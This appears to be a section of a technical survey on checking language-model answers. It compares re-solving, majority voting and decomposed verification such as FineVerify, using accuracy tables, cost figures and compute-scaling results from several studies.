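Models share many of their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement is chance, since there are only a few options. But a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

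Using a verifier from another developer may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared errors more often. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where judges chose the better of two responses, the developer made little difference.

Similar solutions may be a better sign than a shared developer that a verifier will accept a solver's wrong answers. Lu and colleagues compared the text of different models' solutions and found that the more closely a verifier's solutions matched the solver's, the more often it accepted wrong answers, even when the two models came from different families.

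*Correlated Errors* also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. If that continues, re-solving with better models will be less likely to reject right answers, but a second attempt will have a harder time catching the errors that remain.

### FineVerify against repeated attempts

Majority voting solves the task many times and takes the most common answer, so comparing it with a decomposed check is a direct test of re-solving against decomposition. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison with FineVerify, which combines repeated searches with a fixed list of sub-questions.

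A language model writes the list of sub-questions from the question alone, before the search agent proposes any answer, and the verifier uses the same list for every candidate. The verifier labels each sub-question "supported", "contradicted" or "not found", and the candidate's score is the share labelled "supported". The search ends if a candidate scores 1. Otherwise the agent searches again, up to a set number of attempts, and the system then returns the candidate with the highest score. If the agent proposes the same answer twice, the system reuses the earlier result.

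Zhao and colleagues tested this on 564 questions from four sets. One set, BrowseComp-Plus, uses a fixed collection of documents, and the others use live web search. The same model searched for answers and verified them. The methods below the first row drew on the same four attempts, although FineVerify could stop before using them all. The costs are for GPT-5 mini.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Cost per question |
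|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2% | 71.3% | $0.11 |
| Majority vote | 60.1% | 73.1% | $0.41 |
| Vote weighted by self-rated confidence | 65.6% | 75.0% | $0.41 |
| Answer with the highest self-rated confidence | 65.8% | 75.5% | $0.41 |
| One overall verification score | 64.7% | 75.2% | $0.59 |
| Synthesis of the four answers | 66.3% | 76.8% | $0.48 |
| FineVerify | 67.4% | 76.9% | $0.45 |

FineVerify clearly beat majority voting, by 41 questions with GPT-5 mini and 22 with Gemini. It beat synthesis, in which a model reads all four candidates and writes a final answer, by only six questions with GPT-5 mini and one with Gemini, so either lead could easily be due to chance.

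The overall verification score is the closest comparison with a whole-answer check. The verifier could search for evidence and was told to estimate what fraction of the requirements the evidence supported. It made this estimate in one judgment, without a fixed list of requirements. Separate labels did better by 2.7 and 1.7 points.

The test could have favored FineVerify because Zhao and colleagues corrected ten of the 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, in which FineVerify's labels had exposed errors, before measuring accuracy. One question treated the writer of an article about *The Little Mermaid* and the winner of an architecture medal as the same person, when they only shared a name. On 150 other questions without corrections, accuracy with GPT-5 mini was 64.0% for FineVerify, 63.3% for the overall score, 62.7% for synthesis and 56.0% for majority voting. FineVerify's lead over the overall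 score was only one question.

The gap grew with more attempts. On the original BrowseComp-Plus questions, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 60.5% with four, 67.5% with 12 and 70.0% with 16. Its score with 12 attempts was higher than the larger GPT-5's in the same test. Majority voting barely improved, because a right answer that appears only once or twice in 16 attempts can't win a vote. The confidence and overall-score methods improved at first and then levelled off or rose slowly, and synthesis stopped improving after 12 attempts.

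### Why missing evidence counts

With four attempts, GPT-5 mini found a right answer for only about 61% of the questions on BrowseComp-Plus. When the candidates included a right answer, FineVerify selected one 99.2% of the time. The search was therefore the limiting factor, which explains why more attempts helped. On DeepSearchQA, one of the live-web benchmarks, FineVerify selected a right answer 89.0% of the time when one was available. Live pages vary in quality, and some can't be read with a simple page visit.

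The treatment of "not found" made a large difference. Zhao and colleagues tried giving that label 0, half a point or a full point, and also tried having a model read all the labels and choose a score:

| Score for "not found" | GPT-5 mini, BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5 mini, DeepSearchQA | Gemini, BrowseComp-Plus | Gemini, DeepSearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 77.0% | 66.5% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 61.0% | 76.5% | 67.0% | 90.0% |
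| 1 | 50.5% | 73.5% | 64.5% | 85.5% |
| Model chooses the overall score | 60.5% | 75.0% | 66.5% | 89.5% |

Giving missing evidence full credit removed nearly all of the benefit for GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, probably because evidence rarely contradicts a wrong answer outright. For example, a page may list a medal's winners, but few pages state that a particular botanist never won it.

A small sample of labels fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues examined five wrong answers from each model. GPT-5 mini's wrong answers passed 43.3% of their checks, and another 51.7% were labeled "not found". Gemini's passed 80.7%. Only 4% to 5% of the checks found a contradiction. Human reviewers agreed with about 96% of the labels in the sample, so most of the passes were correct and the wrong answers did meet many of the requirements.

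Right answers passed 94.8% of their checks with GPT-5 mini and 96.9% with Gemini. BrowseComp-Plus questions have about 13 sub-questions each, so if the failures were independent, a right answer would get a perfect score only half to two-thirds of the time. A verifier that required a perfect score would then reject the other third to half of right answers. FineVerify requires a perfect score only to stop early, so it can still return a right answer that scored 12 out of 13.

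The number of sub-questions also affects the cost. On BrowseComp-Plus, FineVerify was the most expensive method, at $0.44 per question against $0.34 for voting. The other sets had three or four sub-questions per question. On one of them, the search questions from GAIA, FineVerify cost less than voting ($0.24 against $0.28) because FineVerify often stopped before the fourth attempt.

Splitting the question caused few problems. Reviewers found all 30 of GPT-5 mini's sampled lists faithful to the original question, and 29 of Gemini's 30. In the other list, Gemini split "nominated twice for a writing award" into one nomination and "a second writing award", which changed what the verifier had to count. But these questions all had short answers, and a report or a table would be harder to turn into a complete list.

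### When solving first makes a better judge

Wan and colleagues saw verifiers start solving the task again instead of checking the answer. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite problem, in which judges could solve a question but didn't use their solution. When choosing the better of two responses, the judges were wrong 14.9% to 35.2% of the time on questions they could solve themselves.

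In one question, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point that must be on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2. The point is therefore (8, 2), and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly on its own, but as a judge it preferred a response that halved the 4, got the point (2, 2) and answered 4. It also criticized the correct response for using the point (8, 2).

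Sun and colleagues trained the same model to solve each question before judging the responses. It earned half a point for a good solution and half for the right verdict. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 72.7%, and the share of solvable questions it judged wrongly fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict lowered this share to 30.4%, and rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%. Practice at solving therefore made the model a worse judge unless training also rewarded right verdicts.

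Solving the question first can't help a judge whose solution is wrong. When Sun and colleagues gave several models the correct answer, all of the models judged about 95% of the pairs correctly, so much of the difference between judges came from how well they solved the questions. The study didn't include a decomposed check, so it doesn't show whether separate questions about each response would have helped as much.

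### Letting the verifier give the answer

If a verifier is a better solver than the model it checks, it may be simplest to use the verifier's own answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times, and a second model watched the video and picked one of those answers. The second model also answered the questions without seeing Qwen's answers.

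On TempCompass, one of the five sets, Muse Spark 1.1 picked the right answer 87.2% of the time, eight points more than a majority vote of the eight original answers. But it scored about one point higher when it answered the questions directly. The original answers therefore added nothing to its accuracy on this set, and the gain over the majority vote came from using a better solver.

Phi-3.5, a much weaker model, showed the reverse on the Video-Holmes set. Its accuracy rose from 32.5% alone to 51.8% when it could choose from the candidates, but a majority vote scored 58.9%, so adding Phi-3.5 made the system worse than voting. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, even the two strongest verifiers did worse.

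The second model in this study picked from the whole list at once, so the results concern whole-answer checks. They still suggest that any test of a decomposed check should also measure how often the verifier answers the original question correctly.

### More solutions or more verification

A fixed budget can pay for more attempts at a task or for more checking of each attempt. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two on mathematics and science problems. In the verification method, a model wrote out a check of each solution, often several times, and the solution with the highest average score won. For S solutions and V checks of each, the cost is

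C = S × (1 + λV)

where one solution costs 1 and each check costs λ. The fine-tuned verifiers had λ = 2. With 32 checks, each solution therefore cost 65 units, and the budget for verifying four solutions could instead have paid for a vote among 260.

Earlier comparisons had used equal numbers of solutions and ignored the cost of checking, which made verification look much better. When Singhi and colleagues counted that cost, voting won at small budgets, and verification won only at large ones:

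| Model and problems | Compute needed to match voting | Compute needed for the gain shown | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | nearly 100% |

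Voting stops improving after about 128 attempts in the first row, because more attempts no longer change which answer is most common. Verification can find a right answer even when it isn't the most common one. It helped more on hard problems, and the benefit also depended on the quality of the verifier. Fine-tuning a model for verification let it reach the same accuracy with as little as one-sixteenth of the compute.

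With the verification method, the best number of solutions grew roughly as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. A user with ten times the budget would generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with newer models in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. Producing 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025 took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ calculations, and having a model write one check of each took another 3.1 × 10¹⁶. A small model that read each solution and returned a score without writing anything added only 2%. Choosing the solution with the highest score gave 60.8% accuracy, worse than the 66.6% from voting, but combining the scores with the vote gave 69.1%. An unreliable verifier that uses little computation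 can therefore still help if it adjusts the vote instead of replacing it. As in the earlier study, written checks did better at very large computing budgets.

All these verifiers judged whole solutions. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested decomposed checking more directly by running Theoria, the step-by-step system mentioned earlier, with small open models. On 100 graduate-level science questions, the solver's first answers were right 56.3% of the time. Over three runs, Theoria accepted an answer in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the accepted answers were right. Theoria used about 45,000 output tokens per question, roughly the same number as eight or nine ordinary attempts.

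A vote among eight attempts, which accepted an answer only when enough of them agreed, also accepted answers to 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of those answers were right. The 4.8-point difference could be due to chance (95% interval −8.2 to 18.5). A vote among 30 attempts accepted answers to 41% of the questions, and 92.7% of those were right, but it used more than 1.5 times as many tokens in total as the step-by-step check.

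Some of the step-by-step check's failures came from preparing the parts. In a separate run with a weaker setup, 52 of the 88 questions that ran to completion ended because the model couldn't rewrite the solution in a valid form, so no judge saw those arguments. On MATH problems, where 96.7% of first answers were already right, checking raised accuracy among accepted answers to 98.5% but left 13% of attempts without an accepted answer.

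Voting did much better in these studies than in FineVerify's. In mathematics, right answers are often common enough to win a vote, and a written check can take more compute than another attempt. Right answers are rarer in long searches, where checking one can take far fewer tool calls than finding it.

### Conditions that favor each method

Splitting a check into steps helps if checking a step is more reliable than carrying it out, or if the verifier can recheck a disputed step without starting again. The length of the task isn't enough by itself. If a task has 100 steps and a solver gets each right 99% of the time, a second attempt is right only 37% of the time, so comparing answers with it would reject 63% of right answers. A verifier that checks the 100 steps separately, with a 1% chance of wrongly failing each, also rejects 63% of right answers.

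There is some evidence that checking steps is more reliable than solving the problem again, at least in mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the steps of their own solutions to hard problems. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This difference matters because a model that accepted every step would have scored the same on both.

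The choice also depends on the solver's accuracy. When most attempts are right, a second attempt or a vote among a few attempts takes little compute, and a longer check adds little. When right answers are rare, a second attempt usually fails too. A decomposed check can then recognize a right answer, but only if some attempt produces one.

If the solver and the verifier are likely to share errors, new evidence is more useful than another attempt. FineVerify used the same model to search and verify, but its verifier looked up each requirement. Similarly, DeepVerifier looked up the answers to its follow-up questions.

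Solving the task again has an advantage when nobody can write a complete list of requirements. A second attempt at a calculation tests the final number even if the verifier hasn't thought of every way it could go wrong. But the answers must be easy to compare, as numbers are. Two correct proofs or two good reports can have almost nothing in common.

For such outputs, the practical alternative is usually to judge the whole answer several times. Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with up to 64 whole-solution judgments, and OSVerify did at least as well at every token budget they plotted. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the trained validator reached the same error recall with about a quarter of the compute. Most of the benefit from splitting came from dividing the solution twice, so finer divisions would use more compute for little gain.

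### Solving single parts again

A verifier can combine the two methods by re-solving only parts of the task. For example, it can look up when Marta Oberlin's first monograph appeared without seeing the solver's date. This avoids the main weakness of re-solving the whole task, because finding one date is much easier than finding the right botanist.

Suppose a task has ten parts, and a second attempt at any part is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. Re-solving the whole task would be right 60% of the time, so it would reject 40% of right answers. Re-solving each part once and rejecting the answer on any disagreement would reject the same share, but it would also show which parts are in dispute. If the verifier tries each disputed part twice more and rejects the answer only when at least two of the three attempts at a part disagree with the solver, it rejects about 5% of right answers.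 For a right answer, this takes 11 attempts at single parts on average, a tenth more work than re-solving the task once.

Decomposed checking saves work only if the verifier can do one part of the task separately. In the number triangle, a verifier can recompute one sum from the two numbers above it, but in a long search, a later step may make no sense without the earlier ones.

*ODSA* (2026) describes a system that solves a problem again only if the answer survives other checks. Its verifier receives the problem and a final answer without any of the working. It is told to assume that the answer is wrong, test it against every condition, look for a counterexample and try the extreme cases. If none of this refutes the answer, the verifier solves the problem itself to confirm it.

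The last step could still do harm if the verifier's solution is wrong. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) warns that a verifier can replace a right answer with a wrong one if it merely writes another fluent solution. The paper recommends recording whether the verifier found a specific inconsistency, such as a failed condition or an arithmetic error, and whether it kept the answer when it found none. If an answer has passed every condition but the second solution differs, rechecking the answer seems better than rejecting it.

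*Solver Agent* (2026) applies re-solving to single claims in theoretical physics. The solver keeps a ledger of its claims and the earlier results that each one uses. A reviewer with separate instructions and tools restates a claim, checks that those results support it, and tries to derive it by another route or test it on special cases. When the solver proposes a final answer, a second reviewer works backward from it through the ledger to the original problem. If the solver then changes any part of the solution, the verdict no longer counts and the system has to review the solution again.
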